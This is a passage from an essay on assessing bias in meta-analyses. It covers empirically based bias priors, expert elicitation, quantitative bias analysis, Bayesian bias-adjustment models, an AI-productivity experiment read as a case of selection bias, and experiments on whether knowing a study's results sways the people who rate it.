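Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta-analysis using empirically based priors*, showed how to turn these measurements into a correction without asking a judge for a number. Their model gives each flawed trial i a bias β_i, and treats the sound trials as unbiased:

β_i ~ N(b, κ²)

b ~ N(b₀, φ²)

Here b is the average bias among the flawed trials in the new meta-analysis, and κ² is the variance of individual trials' biases around b. Across meta-analyses, b varies with mean b₀ and variance φ². Researchers estimate b₀, κ² and φ² from collections of past meta-analyses. To adjust one flawed trial, the analyst subtracts b₀ from its log odds ratio and adds κ² + φ² to its variance, plus a little more because b₀ is an estimate.

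Unlike Turner and colleagues' model, this one allows for bias that the flawed trials share. The variance φ² of the shared part, b, limits how much averaging those trials can help. Welton and colleagues found that flawed trials add little precision, however many or large they are, unless information from sound trials is scarce.

Sterne applied the model to the clozapine trials, using figures from an influential 1995 study by Kenneth Schulz and colleagues. The correction reduced the share of the weight carried by trials with poor or unclear concealment from 81% to 37%.

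Villner and Bottai point out that the model depends on exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst has no reason to expect the biases in the new trials to be larger or smaller than those in the old ones. The choice of old trials can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose a reviewer has to correct a randomised trial of anti-D with poorly concealed allocation. *Between-trial heterogeneity in meta-analyses may be partially explained by reported design characteristics* reports that Schulz's 250 trials came from 33 meta-analyses in pregnancy and childbirth. Those trials match her field, while ROBES is newer and much larger, and it covers all of medicine.

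With Sterne's estimates from the Schulz data, the expected bias is −0.47 on the log scale, a ratio of 0.63, and the variances add up to 0.32. However large the trial, it could then get no more weight than an unbiased trial with about 6 events per arm. The ROBES figures for the same flaw give a ratio of 0.92 and a total variance of about 0.006, which raises that limit to more than 300 events per arm. The ROBES variances are imprecise, and using the upper ends of their intervals would lower the limit to about 40. Even so, a reviewer who consults data before judging still has to make a large judgement about which data to consult.

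The size of the bias also varies with the type of outcome. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* (2024) reports an average ratio of 0.68 for drug side effects in trials with unblinded participants. On the log scale, this is nearly three times the ROBES average for blinding.

For many studies, no suitable data exist. *Adjusting for Ascertainment Bias in Meta-Analysis of Penetrance for Cancer Risk* (2024) concerns studies that overstate the cancer risk from inherited gene variants because of how they recruited people. There were too few measurements of this bias, so the paper uses figures from randomised trials of treatments, which have quite different flaws. The anti-D reviewer has a similar problem with Växjö, because ROBES has no data on historical controls. The childhood cancer comparison by Moroz and colleagues is a closer match, and its median ratios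 suggest a bias of roughly 0.86, but whether that figure applies to pregnant women in Sweden is a matter of opinion.

A base rate can help even when a method uses no distributions for bias. Zou and Ding calculate how large a bias would have to be to overturn a result, and a reviewer must then judge whether a bias that large is plausible. For the eight anti-D studies, it would have to be an odds ratio of about 0.43, which on the log scale is six times the average that ROBES found for lack of blinding. The comparison is loose because most of these studies were not randomised, but it gives the reviewer some basis for that judgement.

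### Five ways to use data and opinion

The data-only method treats all trials with the same ratings alike. A judge who reads the details might notice that one trial rated "unclear" was probably sound and another was badly flawed. Rhodes and colleagues wanted to use both the data and judges' knowledge of each trial, so they tried five methods on two Cochrane meta-analyses. One contained 10 trials of intravenous immunoglobulin, an antibody treatment, for preventing sepsis in premature or underweight babies. The other contained 25 trials of antidepressants for physically ill people with depression.

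The researchers first sorted the trials by their ratings for sequence generation, allocation concealment and blinding. For each combination of ratings, they used 64 ROBES meta-analyses with subjective outcomes to derive a distribution for the bias in a new trial. The 12 judges then spent one day assessing the 31 trials that had at least one high or unclear rating. They worked from summary sheets and did not see the original papers.

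1. Data only: the analyst uses the distribution for the trial's combination of ratings, and nobody gives an opinion.
2. Opinion only: judges mark a range on a plain scale, as in Turner and colleagues' method, except that the range should have a 50% chance of containing the bias.
3. Statistical combination: the analyst merges the opinions from the plain scale with the data by Bayes' rule.
4. Marking the display: judges see a graph of the data-based distribution and mark their range on it.
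5. Choosing areas: judges see the same graph divided into quarters, and choose every quarter in which the bias might lie.

The statistical combination weights each source by 1 divided by its variance. In the sepsis trials, the typical standard deviation was 0.16 for the judges' unaided opinions and 0.09 for the data. The weights are therefore about 39 and 123, so the data receive about three-quarters of the total weight. The combined standard deviation is about 0.08.

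For each method, the table gives the median standard deviation of the bias distributions, on the log scale, and the corrected treatment effect. For sepsis, an odds ratio below 1 favours the treatment, and for antidepressants, an odds ratio above 1 does.

| Method | Sepsis: spread | Sepsis: odds ratio (95% interval) | Antidepressants: spread | Antidepressants: odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
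| No correction | – | 0.58 (0.27–1.00) | – | 2.56 (1.94–3.54) |
| Data only | 0.09 | 0.78 (0.35–1.22) | 0.08 | 2.30 (1.71–2.77) |
| Opinion only | 0.16 | 0.67 (0.32–1.07) | 0.20 | 2.24 (1.69–3.08) |
| Statistical combination | 0.08 | 0.67 (0.32–1.07) | 0.08 | 2.29 (1.75–3.15) |
| Marking the display | 0.10 | 0.69 (0.33–1.09) | 0.14 | 2.26 (1.72–3.10) |
| Choosing areas | 0.06 | 0.68 (0.33–1.07) | 0.05 | 2.28 (1.75–3.11) |

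Judges gave the widest distributions when they relied on unaided opinion and the narrowest when they chose areas on the graph. In the sepsis trials, a typical unaided judgement gave a 67% range of 0.77 to 1.06, while a typical choice of areas gave a range of 0.82 to 0.92. The judges were much more certain with the graph, although they knew nothing more about the particular trial.

Yet the corrected effects hardly differ, apart from the data-only result for sepsis. In those trials, the unexplained variance between studies was about 0.33 after correction, which is so large that it makes little difference whether the variance for bias is 0.026 (0.16 squared) or 0.004 (0.06 squared). The choice of method would matter more for a few large trials with similar results.

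In a 2017 conference abstract, Rhodes and colleagues recommended combining data and opinion. They were more cautious in the full 2019 paper, where they made no strong recommendation among the methods and advised analysts who combine the two to report the data-only result as well.

### Is the display an anchor?

The graph risks anchoring judges because it shows them a number before they have formed their own. Rhodes and colleagues were aware of this and told judges that their ranges could extend beyond the ends of both the plain scale and the graph. No judge who was shown the graph went beyond its ends, and most of the areas they chose were close to its middle.

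The judges also agreed with one another far more when they marked the display than when they used the plain scale. On the plain scale, real differences between trials accounted for 16% of the variation in their answers for sepsis and 19% for antidepressants, and the rest came from differences between judges. On the display, the figures rose to 65% and 79%. Agreement would also rise if everyone simply copied the graph, so the increase doesn't show that their judgments improved. Trials with different ratings came with different graphs, so judges who copied them would separate the trials in the same way and agree perfectly without having thought about any of them.

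The narrowing is just as hard to interpret, because the same 12 people did all the tasks in a fixed order. They used the plain scale in the first session and did both tasks with the graph in the second, after a talk on meta-epidemiology and the ROBES data. By then the judges had learned something about typical biases, which is a good reason to be more certain. But they also could have anchored on the graph, or may have stuck to the figures they wrote down in the first session.

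Each judge saw each trial only once, so nobody was repeating an answer about the same trial. But a judge who had answered 0.85 to 0.95 for several unblinded trials in the first session could easily have kept doing so in the second out of habit. Practice alone might also have narrowed the ranges. A group that used the plain scale in both sessions would have shown how much of the narrowing was due to practice and habit, and a group that saw the graph first would have shown its effect on people with no earlier answers. The study had neither group, so there is no way to know how much of the narrowing came from learning, from anchoring on the graph or from anchoring on the judges' own first figures.

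Part of the narrowing in the areas method comes from arithmetic. A judge who chooses all four quarters gets the spread of the graph itself, and any other choice gives a narrower one. Choosing the middle two quarters cuts the standard deviation by slightly more than half. Judges therefore have no way to record the opinion that a trial is harder to predict than the data imply.

It also invites overconfidence. Judges were supposed to choose every quarter in which the bias might lie. Rhodes and colleagues describe 36 choices, of which 11 covered a single quarter and 19 covered two. If the graph is right and the judges cannot tell which trials are unusual, a single quarter will contain the bias 25% of the time, and two quarters 50%. Only about half of the 36 choices would then include the true value, even though the judges had in effect ruled out the other quarters. The narrow ranges are justified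 only if the summary sheets let judges place a trial within the distribution.

### Why a base rate should move a judge

The main reply to the charge of anchoring is that a judge should change her estimate when she sees relevant data. Psychologists often study anchoring with numbers that should make no difference, and Chapman and Johnson (2000) called their chapter on the subject *Incorporating the Irrelevant*. The average bias in hundreds of similar trials, by contrast, is relevant. If a judge thinks that an unblinded trial is biased by 0.98, learns that such trials average 0.85, and changes her figure to 0.88, she has reasoned well. She would have reasoned worse if she had ignored the data to protect her independence.

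The useful test is whether judges move further than the data justify. The statistical combination, which updates their unaided opinions with the data by Bayes' rule, gives a rough standard. For antidepressants, the combination has a spread of 0.08, whereas the judges who marked the display kept a spread of 0.14. For sepsis, the figures are 0.08 and 0.10. By this standard, judges who saw the graph were less certain than they could have been. The centres of their ranges did move almost all the way to the data. For antidepressants, the typical ratio was 0.85 on the plain scale, 0.81 in the data, 0.82 in the statistical combination and 0.81 when judges marked the display. The gap of 0.01 between the last two medians is far too small to show an excessive pull.

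The standard is flawed because Bayes' rule treats the judges' opinions and the data as separate evidence, and they may not be. Rhodes and colleagues recruited people with detailed experience of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool, many of whom would have known from the literature that flawed trials exaggerate effects by around 10%. Their unaided answers averaged 0.90 for sepsis and 0.85 for antidepressants, fairly close to the data. If those answers already drew on published averages, combining them with the data counts the same evidence twice. The resulting spread of 0.08 is then too narrow, and the judges who kept wider ranges may have been right.

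A more serious doubt is that the graphs may have been too narrow. Their typical standard deviation was 0.08 or 0.09, whereas the published ROBES figures for lack of blinding with subjective outcomes imply about 0.3 for a new trial, even before adding any uncertainty from poor randomisation. The graphs came from a smaller set of meta-analyses in the same database and used a different version of the model, and neither analysis estimates the variation precisely. Welton and colleagues had already warned that corrected effects are sensitive to how analysts model such data. A smooth curve shows a judge none of this uncertainty, and if it is three times too narrow, she will be overconfident even if she uses it correctly.

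## The case for judging bias with the results in view

A judge cannot learn about a problem peculiar to one study from the averages of past trials. Some of these problems appear only in the data, so a judge who is not allowed to see the data cannot notice them.

A judge needs the counts to tell how much drop-outs matter. Some women in the Växjö study probably missed the antibody test. Only two treated women tested positive for antibodies, so if two more developed them but missed the test, the odds ratio should have been 0.48 rather than 0.24. If the condition were common, two missed cases would hardly matter. The judge also needs the counts to see whether more women dropped out of one group than the other.

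Some results are suspicious because the treatment could not have produced them. Suppose women in Växjö who refused the injection had done as well as those who accepted it. The injection can't have helped the women who refused it, so something else must have set them apart from the controls. Disagreement between studies can be just as useful. If seven studies find a modest benefit and an eighth finds a huge one, a reviewer has good reason to reread the eighth and may find a flaw she missed the first time.

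Lash (2007), in *Bias analysis applied to Agricultural Health Study publications*, examined a real case from the Agricultural Health Study, which followed more than 57,000 licensed pesticide users in Iowa and North Carolina. One analysis compared users of the weedkiller glyphosate with non-users. After adjustment for age, glyphosate users developed multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, at 1.1 times the rate of non-users (95% interval 0.5 to 2.4). After further adjustment for education, other pesticides and several more factors, the ratio was 2.6 (0.7 to 9.4).

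Lash calculated that the extra factors would have had to produce a 2.36-fold change in the ratio, and that education, for example, could account for at most a 1.18-fold change. A better explanation was that the second analysis left out everyone with missing answers, which cut the sample from 54,315 people to 40,719. The original researchers had noticed that the ratio was higher in this smaller group even without adjustment. A judge who read only the methods could have learned that a quarter of the participants had incomplete answers, but not that the ratio would more than double without them. Chance may also have contributed, since there were only 32 cases in all.

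### Correcting for a factor nobody measured

Education may be a confounder here, a factor that influences both who is exposed and who falls ill. Researchers can adjust for the confounders they measured. For those they didn't measure, epidemiologists use quantitative bias analysis, a family of methods for calculating what a study would have found without a particular bias. The analyst writes an equation for the bias and supplies the missing numbers, known as bias parameters.

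Brown, Hunnicutt and colleagues (2024), in *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology*, give a simple equation for a confounder that people either have or lack:

corrected risk ratio = observed risk ratio / B

B = [p₁(R − 1) + 1] / [p₀(R − 1) + 1]

Here p₁ and p₀ are the shares of treated and untreated people who have the confounder, and R is the factor by which the confounder multiplies their risk. The top of the fraction is the factor by which the confounder raises the average risk in the treated group, and the bottom is the corresponding factor for the untreated group. B is therefore the risk ratio that the confounder would produce if the treatment did nothing.

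Suppose a study finds that babies are 1.57 times as likely to have a birth defect if their mothers took a certain drug in early pregnancy, but the researchers did not ask about smoking. The analyst assumes that smoking triples the risk, and that 30% of the treated women smoked, against 10% of the others. The bias factor, B, is then (0.3 × 2 + 1)/(0.1 × 2 + 1), or 1.33, and the corrected risk ratio is 1.57/1.33 = 1.18. Smoking would explain most of the apparent harm, but 44% of the treated women would have to be smokers for it to explain all of it.

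None of the three assumed numbers comes from the study's result, so the analyst could choose them before seeing it. *Quantitative bias analysis in practice*, a review of software for these calculations, explains that analysts have to specify such numbers before running the bias analysis, because the observed data cannot supply them. But by then, analysts normally know what the study found.

Knowing the result helps the analyst decide which biases to analyze. In *Good practices for quantitative bias analysis*, Lash, Fox and colleagues (2014) suggest giving more attention to biases that could credibly explain the finding. For example, if a study finds no link between vaccination and autism, errors in the records deserve close attention because they usually make a real link harder to detect. The size of an effect can also rule out an explanation. When critics suggested that a gene might cause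 both smoking and lung cancer, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues showed that any such factor would need to be associated with each at least as strongly as smoking was with lung cancer. They needed to know the strength of that association to make this argument.

A correction based on a single set of assumed numbers looks more certain than it is. The analyst can instead give each parameter a probability distribution, draw values from the distributions thousands of times, and correct the result each time. Lash did this for glyphosate. He assumed that the extra factors could have changed the ratio by a factor of 1 to 1.56, and that the records of who had used glyphosate were about 79% to 87% accurate. The median corrected ratio was 1.5, and 95% of the corrected ratios lay between 0.4 and 8.9.

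Such corrections can matter for policy. By the early 2000s, more than a dozen studies had linked electromagnetic fields in homes to childhood leukaemia. Conventional meta-analyses put the relative risk between 1.3 and 2.3, and some groups called for costly measures such as moving power lines. Lash and colleagues recount that a bias analysis then found that more credible intervals could easily include no effect.

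### Whether to fix the numbers in advance

The argument for these calculations is that people judge bias badly without them. In an article on heuristic thinking, also from 2007, Lash argued that researchers who discuss a study's limitations only in words tend to underestimate both the bias and their own uncertainty. They also focus on the study's own evidence and neglect other research. Warnings to interpret results cautiously do not solve the problem. Lash (2007), in *A few random thoughts about systematic error bias analysis*, added that these errors tend to favour the conclusion that an exposure caused the disease. IARC likewise urges researchers to replace general remarks about limitations with numerical estimates.

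This is a good argument for calculating the bias, but a weaker one for seeing the results before judging it. If people who know a study's result underestimate its bias, hiding the result might also help them.

Lash and colleagues recommend writing a protocol for the bias analysis, but they allow later changes to the bias parameters if the analyst records them and gives reasons. The protocol can be written after the study's result is known, and has to be when someone reanalyses published work, as in the glyphosate case. Lash counts easy revision as an advantage. Once someone has programmed the analysis, a critic who dislikes one of the assumed distributions can quickly try another.

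Sander Greenland, who co-wrote the 2014 guidance, was more wary in a 2017 commentary, *The Need for Cognitive Science in Methodology*. He described several distortions in how analysts think, including the habits of favouring the hypothesis of no effect without a scientific reason and treating a model's assumptions as established facts. He argued that bias analysis can counter the second habit but can also introduce new distortions if the analyst chooses misleading parameters. He recommended that training in research methods cover these psychological problems as well as statistical ones. Such training might make analysts more careful, but it would not let readers tell whether an analyst had chosen parameters to suit the result.

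### Letting a model revise the bias

The analyst can also leave the revision to a statistical model. She supplies prior distributions for the bias and the true effect, and the model updates both from the results. This avoids counting the data twice, provided that she did not use the same results to choose the priors.

*Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis* (Jung and Aloe, 2025) applied a bias-adjustment model to 76 studies of co-teaching, in which two or more teachers share a class. An ordinary meta-analysis estimated that co-teaching raised pupils' achievement by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.03 to 0.20). But 41 of the studies had a high risk of bias, 33 had an unclear risk, and only two had a low risk.

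Their model is a mixture, which means that it treats the studies as coming from two groups without knowing for certain which study belongs to which:

study's underlying effect ~ (1 − π) N(μ, τ²) + π N(μ + B, τ²/q)

Sound studies have effects centred on the true average, μ. Biased studies make up a share π of the total, and their effects are centred on μ + B, where B is the average bias. The between-study variance is τ² for sound studies and τ²/q for biased ones, where q is between 0 and 1, so the biased studies are more spread out. A result far above the others is more likely to come from the biased group, so it has less influence on the estimate of μ.

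Before fitting the model, Jung and Aloe checked what results their priors implied by simulating 10,000 sets of studies from the priors alone. They had begun with vague priors, under which any value of π was equally likely and B could be anything from 0 to 10. These implied that the average study would find an effect of 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 standard deviations, which is absurd for a teaching method and well above the largest effect in the real data, 1.78. They therefore replaced the vague prior for π with one based on the studies' risk-of-bias ratings.

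A check like this catches assumptions that nobody would defend after seeing their consequences. It is safest to compare the simulations with findings from other research, because an analyst who adjusts her priors until they match the results at hand is again using those results twice.

Jung and Aloe then fitted the model with four different priors for π.

| Share of studies biased: prior median | Share biased: estimate after fitting | Corrected effect (95% interval) |
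|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.03 (−0.34 to 0.16) |
| 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.01 (−0.40 to 0.15) |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.00 (−0.38 to 0.15) |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 (−0.26 to 0.14) |

The benefit of co-teaching nearly disappeared under every prior. However, the estimated share of biased studies stayed close to what Jung and Aloe had assumed, so the 76 results provided very little information about it. The uncorrected model also did better on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Jung and Aloe still consider a correction easier to defend when so many studies are flawed, which is reasonable, but that argument rests on the ratings rather than the results. In simulated data, the model recovered the true effect to within 0.01, though the simulated biases followed the pattern the model assumes.

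A model like this still requires the analyst to choose a prior, even if she has little idea what it should be. Raices Cruz, Troffaes and colleagues (2022), in *A robust Bayesian bias-adjusted random effects model for consideration of uncertainty*, let her use a set of assumptions instead. Unlike Jung and Aloe, they do not try to learn about the biases from the results. They give each study a quality score, which is the proportion of the variance in its underlying effect that comes from real differences between studies rather than from bias. They repeat the analysis for many combinations of scores and report the highest and lowest answers.

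Their example is a set of four trials of rituximab, a drug for rheumatoid arthritis. Reviewers had rated the randomisation "unclear" in all four, so each score could be anything from 0.1 to 0.95. The uncorrected odds ratio was 4.35 in favour of the drug. Across 10,000 combinations of scores, the estimate ranged from 3.77 to 5.19, so the drug appeared to work even at the lowest estimate. Trying many scores is an honest way to handle weak opinions, but the method assumes that each bias is as likely to favour one side as the other. It therefore can't represent the possibility that poor randomisation exaggerated the benefit in all four trials, although it can change how much weight each trial gets.

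### When every study has the same bias

Comparing studies can show how their biases differ, but no model can find a bias they all share from the results alone. If the true effect is θ and every study is off by the same amount b, the results will cluster around θ + b. More studies will make the estimate of that sum more precise, but they won't separate the true effect from the bias. The eight anti-D studies average −1.22 on the log scale. A true effect of −1.22 with no bias would produce that average, but so would a true effect of −0.37 with a shared bias of −0.85.

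The split between effect and bias then depends on prior opinion. In the double-counting example, the judge's variances were 0.16 for the true effect and 0.09 for the bias. If she saw an unlimited number of studies, all with the same bias and again averaging −1.4, Bayes' rule would assign 64% of the surprise to the effect (0.16/0.25) and 36% to the bias. Her estimate of the effect would fall from −0.4 to −0.98, but its standard deviation would still be 0.24. The 95% interval for the odds ratio would run from 0.24 to 0.60, and more studies of the same kind would not narrow it.

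Studies without the bias would narrow the range of values it could take, but there may be few of them, as with co-teaching. Jung and Aloe could separate the bias from the effect only by assuming that the biased studies had a common average bias and that it favoured co-teaching. Assumptions like these have to come from outside the results, whether or not the person making them has seen the results.

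### METR's productivity experiment

Researchers sometimes learn about a bias from a study's participants. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, described such a case. In an experiment in early 2025, it asked experienced programmers to list tasks from their own open-source projects, then randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (interval 2% to 39%).

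In August 2025 METR began a second experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. This time AI reduced the time taken by 18% among the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and by 4% among the new ones (15% less to 9% more). METR concluded that these figures probably understate the benefit, because the developers and tasks that stood to gain most from AI were missing from the data. It called the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit had grown since the first study.

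METR could have written down some of its reasons before the experiment began. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for people who disliked working without AI to decline. Developers also chose which tasks to submit, knowing they might have to do any of them without AI. A reader of the design could have predicted that they would hold back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, which would make AI look less useful than it was.

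Other reasons came from watching and questioning participants. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld tasks for this reason. Some were less likely to finish a task if they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running. Someone judging the study from its design alone might have foreseen some of these problems, but could hardly have guessed how common they were.

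But a judge could have read the surveys, counted the unfinished tasks and estimated the bias in METR's study without knowing the estimated speed-up. A judge of a medical trial can likewise see how many people dropped out of each group without seeing the result. Much of the case for looking at the data is therefore a case for looking at how the study went, which a team can often show a judge without revealing the estimate. The glyphosate study is different because the warning sign was the change in the estimate itself.

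Even with the surveys, the size of the bias remains a matter of opinion. Suppose the withheld tasks would have taken up a fifth of the developers' working time without AI, and AI would have halved the time they took. If AI saved 18% on the rest, the overall saving would be 0.8 × 18% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 24%. But if AI would have saved 18% on the withheld tasks too, leaving them out caused no bias. Developers expected larger savings on those tasks, but METR's first study showed that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

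### Explaining away an unwelcome result

The main objection to judging bias with the results in view is that a judge can always find a bias to explain a result she dislikes. In the birth-defect example, assuming that 30% of the treated women and 10% of the others smoked reduces the risk ratio from 1.57 to 1.18. Swapping the two percentages raises it to 2.09. If nobody measured smoking, a judge can choose whichever assumption suits her view of the drug, perhaps without realising it. METR published its judgement alongside the estimates, so outsiders can't tell whether it would have weighed the same problems differently if the raw figures had shown a large speed-up.

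The reply is that she must publish her reasons and numbers, so other people can check them. Brown and colleagues ask analysts to justify their choice of parameters clearly, and Lash and colleagues encourage them to release their data and code. Lash published a table of every distribution he used for the pesticide studies. A sceptic who doubts that 30% of the treated women smoked can look for a survey of similar women, put its figure into the formula and see what changes. A vague remark that smoking "may have affected the results" can't be tested this way.

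Checking works less well for biases that the judge left out. In one study that Brown and colleagues describe, people who took fluoroquinolone antibiotics had twice the risk of an aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. For smoking to explain this difference, it would have needed a risk ratio of more than 3.41 with either the antibiotics or the aneurysms. The researchers judged from the literature that this was unlikely. But Brown and colleagues point out that other unmeasured factors, such as the severity of the patients' infections, could still have contributed, so a reader could verify the calculation for smoking and still be wrong about the drug.

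Lash and colleagues warn that an analyst who selects biases by their expected direction will end up with "a biased set of biases", and they advise including every bias that may be large, whichever way it points. This qualifies their other advice, which is to concentrate on biases that could explain the finding. *Roadmap for systematic identification and analysis of multiple biases in causal inference* (Wijesuriya, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to draw up the list. As in Turner and colleagues' method, the analyst compares the real study with an idealised one, but she also writes down every assumption needed to treat the two as equivalent. She then corrects for all the plausible failures of these assumptions together, because the resulting biases can interact or partly cancel out.

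Wijesuriya and colleagues tried this on a study of breastfeeding and childhood asthma. They found that it relied on parents' reports of both, did not measure mothers' high blood pressure, included only families who understood English, and lost many children before the final survey. An analyst could have listed nearly all of these problems from the study's design. If she writes such a list before she knows the result, a reader can see whether she later ignored or added items to suit her conclusion.

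New data can also test a judgement made after seeing the results. METR is considering experiments in which it would assign the tasks itself, so that developers could not withhold any. The results could support or undermine METR's explanation, depending on whether AI saves much more time on tasks like those the developers withheld than on the kind they submitted.

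## Does knowing the results change the judgement?

Judging a study's bias before seeing its results is worth the effort only if knowing the results would noticeably change the judgement. Since the 1990s, researchers have run several randomised trials that seem to test this, but in most of them they hid the authors' names and left the results in.

### Trials of blinded raters

Methodologists had argued since the early 1980s that people who grade trials should not know whose work they are grading. In *Assessing the Quality of Reports of Randomized Clinical Trials* (1996), Jadad, Moore and colleagues tested this with 36 reports of pain research. Fourteen raters scored each report from 0 to 5, according to whether it described the trial as randomised and double-blind, whether the methods of randomisation and blinding were sound, and whether it accounted for people who dropped out. Seven of the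 raters, chosen at random, worked from copies without the authors' names and affiliations, the journal, the date, the funders or the acknowledgements. Their scores averaged 2.3, against 2.7 for the seven who saw everything. They also agreed with one another more (0.76 against 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement).

The experiment had only seven people in each group, so two or three strict raters in the blind group could have produced the gap. Three of the four experienced researchers also happened to be in the open group. The gap therefore doesn't establish that a famous name or a good journal earned some trials undeserved credit.

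Moher, Cook and colleagues (1999), in *Assessing the quality of reports of randomised trials*, used a better design. They photocopied the reports of 127 trials twice and blacked out the authors, affiliations, funders and references on one copy. Every rater scored some masked and some open reports, but never both copies of the same one, so a strict rater would lower both averages. On the scale Jadad's team had used, the masked reports scored higher, at 2.74 against 2.55 (a difference of 0.19, with a 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.32). Jadad and colleagues had found the opposite. Moher and colleagues thought it debatable whether such a small difference justified the extra work of masking.

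Two other comparisons hid more information from readers. Jesse Berlin and colleagues (1997) randomly assigned readers to repeat five published meta-analyses either blind or open. The blind readers could not see who had written the papers or which group of patients had received which treatment. Verhagen, de Vet and colleagues (1998), in *Balneotherapy and quality assessment*, used 12 reports on therapeutic bathing for arthritis. According to an earlier conference abstract from the same team, *The effects of blinding articles for quality assessment*, their blinding procedure also removed all information about the results.

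| Comparison | Hidden from blind raters | Quality score, blind against open |
|---|---|---|
| Jadad and colleagues | Authors, affiliations, journal, date, funding | 2.3 against 2.7 |
| Berlin and colleagues | Authors, institutions, journal, which group had which treatment | 7.4 against 8.1 (on a different scale) |
| Moher and colleagues | Authors, affiliations, funding, references | 2.74 against 2.55 |
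| Verhagen and colleagues | Authors, institutions, journal, results | Little difference |

In *Assessing the quality of randomized trials* (1999), four raters also used the 0-to-5 scale to score blinded and unblinded versions of 76 trials. Blinding had no significant effect on their scores.

Morissette, Tricco and colleagues (2011) found six randomised trials for their review, *Blinded versus unblinded assessments of risk of bias*. Two showed no difference, two showed lower scores from blind raters, and one showed higher scores. The sixth didn't report whether its difference was significant. Pooling the five trials with enough data gave a difference of −0.13 standard deviations (interval −0.42 to 0.16), meaning slightly lower scores from blind raters, or possibly no difference. The interval may be too narrow because the analysis did not allow for clustering, such as one rater scoring many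 reports. The reviewers concluded that blinding may not be worth the time it takes.

Any effect of knowing the results looks small next to the disagreement between raters. Ip, Kitsios and colleagues (2011), in *A Process for Robust and Transparent Rating of Study Quality*, had three experienced reviewers grade 11 trials of treatments for sleep apnoea as good, fair or poor. Even with written definitions for every item, the reviewers disagreed on the overall grade for 6 of the 11. When they graded the same trials again without titles, authors or journals, they disagreed on 5. An assistant had also altered some of the text between the two rounds, so the difference of one trial doesn't show whether blinding had any effect. But if three trained colleagues disagree on about half the trials they grade, who sits on a panel could easily matter more than what they know about the trials.

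### Hiding the authors does not hide the results

The blind raters in Jadad's and Moher's experiments could still read what each trial had found. Those experiments tested whether a study's reputation affects its score, so they can't show whether seeing an odds ratio of 0.24 would change a judge's view of the older controls at Växjö.

Berlin's trial came closer, because a reader who doesn't know which group had the drug can't easily tell whether it worked. The blind and open meta-analyses produced almost the same odds ratios, 0.63 and 0.64, which is reassuring about how readers select trials and extract data. But Moher and colleagues point out that Berlin's team did not examine how the quality scores affected the summary. If the scores weren't used in the calculation, differences between blind and open scores couldn't have changed the odds ratios.

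Only one of these comparisons, the one with the bathing trials, clearly hid the results themselves from the blind raters. Eighteen reviewers trained in epidemiology took part, and each report was meant to get five blind and five open assessments. The blind and open assessments gave the reports much the same scores and ranking. Verhagen and colleagues reported no evidence of reviewer bias, but noted that they had used few trials and highly knowledgeable reviewers.

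The ranking matters because the average score can hide the effect of knowing the results. Suppose open raters add half a point to three trials whose results they like and take half a point from three whose results they dislike. The average stays the same, even though knowing the results changed all six scores. Comparing rankings might catch this. A better check would be whether open raters are harsher than blind raters on trials with particular kinds of results. Moher and colleagues did not examine how their open scores related to the trials' estimated effects, which they list as a limitation.

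The raters were also answering fairly easy questions. Checking whether a report calls a trial randomised leaves much less room for opinion than estimating how far the choice of controls could have shifted an odds ratio, so knowing the results is less likely to change the answer. The bathing trials are therefore weak evidence that results don't affect how people fill in a checklist, and they provide almost no evidence about whether results affect estimates of the size of a bias.

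### The same methods with different results

Other researchers have tested the effect of results more directly, by writing one methods section and attaching different findings to it.

Michael Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977) is the classic example. He sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal a manuscript about whether rewards undermine people's interest in a task, a sensitive subject for behaviourists. Every copy described the same procedures, but the results either supported the behaviourist view, contradicted it, were mixed or were missing. Reviewers rated the methods considerably lower when the results contradicted the behaviourist view than when they supported it. The copies without results provide the most useful comparison for a bias panel, but dividing 75 reviewers among all the versions left very small groups.

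Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) ran a larger experiment, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*, with two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of an invented trial of antibiotics in surgery, one in which the treatments differed and one in which they did not. Of the 210 reviewers who replied, 97.3% of those given the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those given the null version. The methods sections were identical, but reviewers scored them 8.24 out of 10 in the positive version and 7.53 in the null version. The p-value of 0.005 for this difference implies a gap of roughly 0.4 standard deviations.

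Emerson's team had also planted errors in both versions. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 of them in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one. The disappointing result apparently made them read more carefully, as people who favor judging with the results in view hope it will. But reviewers of the positive version missed errors they were equally able to find, so a synthesis that included both kinds of study would correct the null studies more than the positive ones.

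How much a result sways judges seems to depend on the question they have to answer. In *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, Koehler (1993) gave research reports to science graduate students and to practising scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both groups rated reports more highly when the findings agreed with their beliefs. The effect was larger for general verdicts, such as overall methodological quality, than for specific ones, such as whether the randomisation was adequate. This fits the trials of blinded raters, which asked narrow questions and found that blinding made little difference. It also suggests that assessing each bias in a study separately, as Turner and colleagues do, may protect judges somewhat even when they know the result. However, estimating the size of a bias leaves much more room for opinion than checking whether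 randomisation was adequate.

Koehler also showed that this behaviour can be rational. If a scientist has good grounds for a belief, a study that contradicts it is more likely than usual to have a flaw. This is a fair defence of the scientists' thinking, but an analyst who subtracted their estimates of bias from the same results would still be double counting.

Peer review is an imperfect model for a bias panel. Peer reviewers decide whether a paper deserves space in a journal, and many think a positive finding deserves it more, so that preference may affect their scores for methods. Emerson's experiment also compared reviewers who saw different results, whereas a team deciding whether to hide results needs to know how judges who see a result differ from judges who see none. That difference could be smaller.

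### Asking a judge to ignore what she knows

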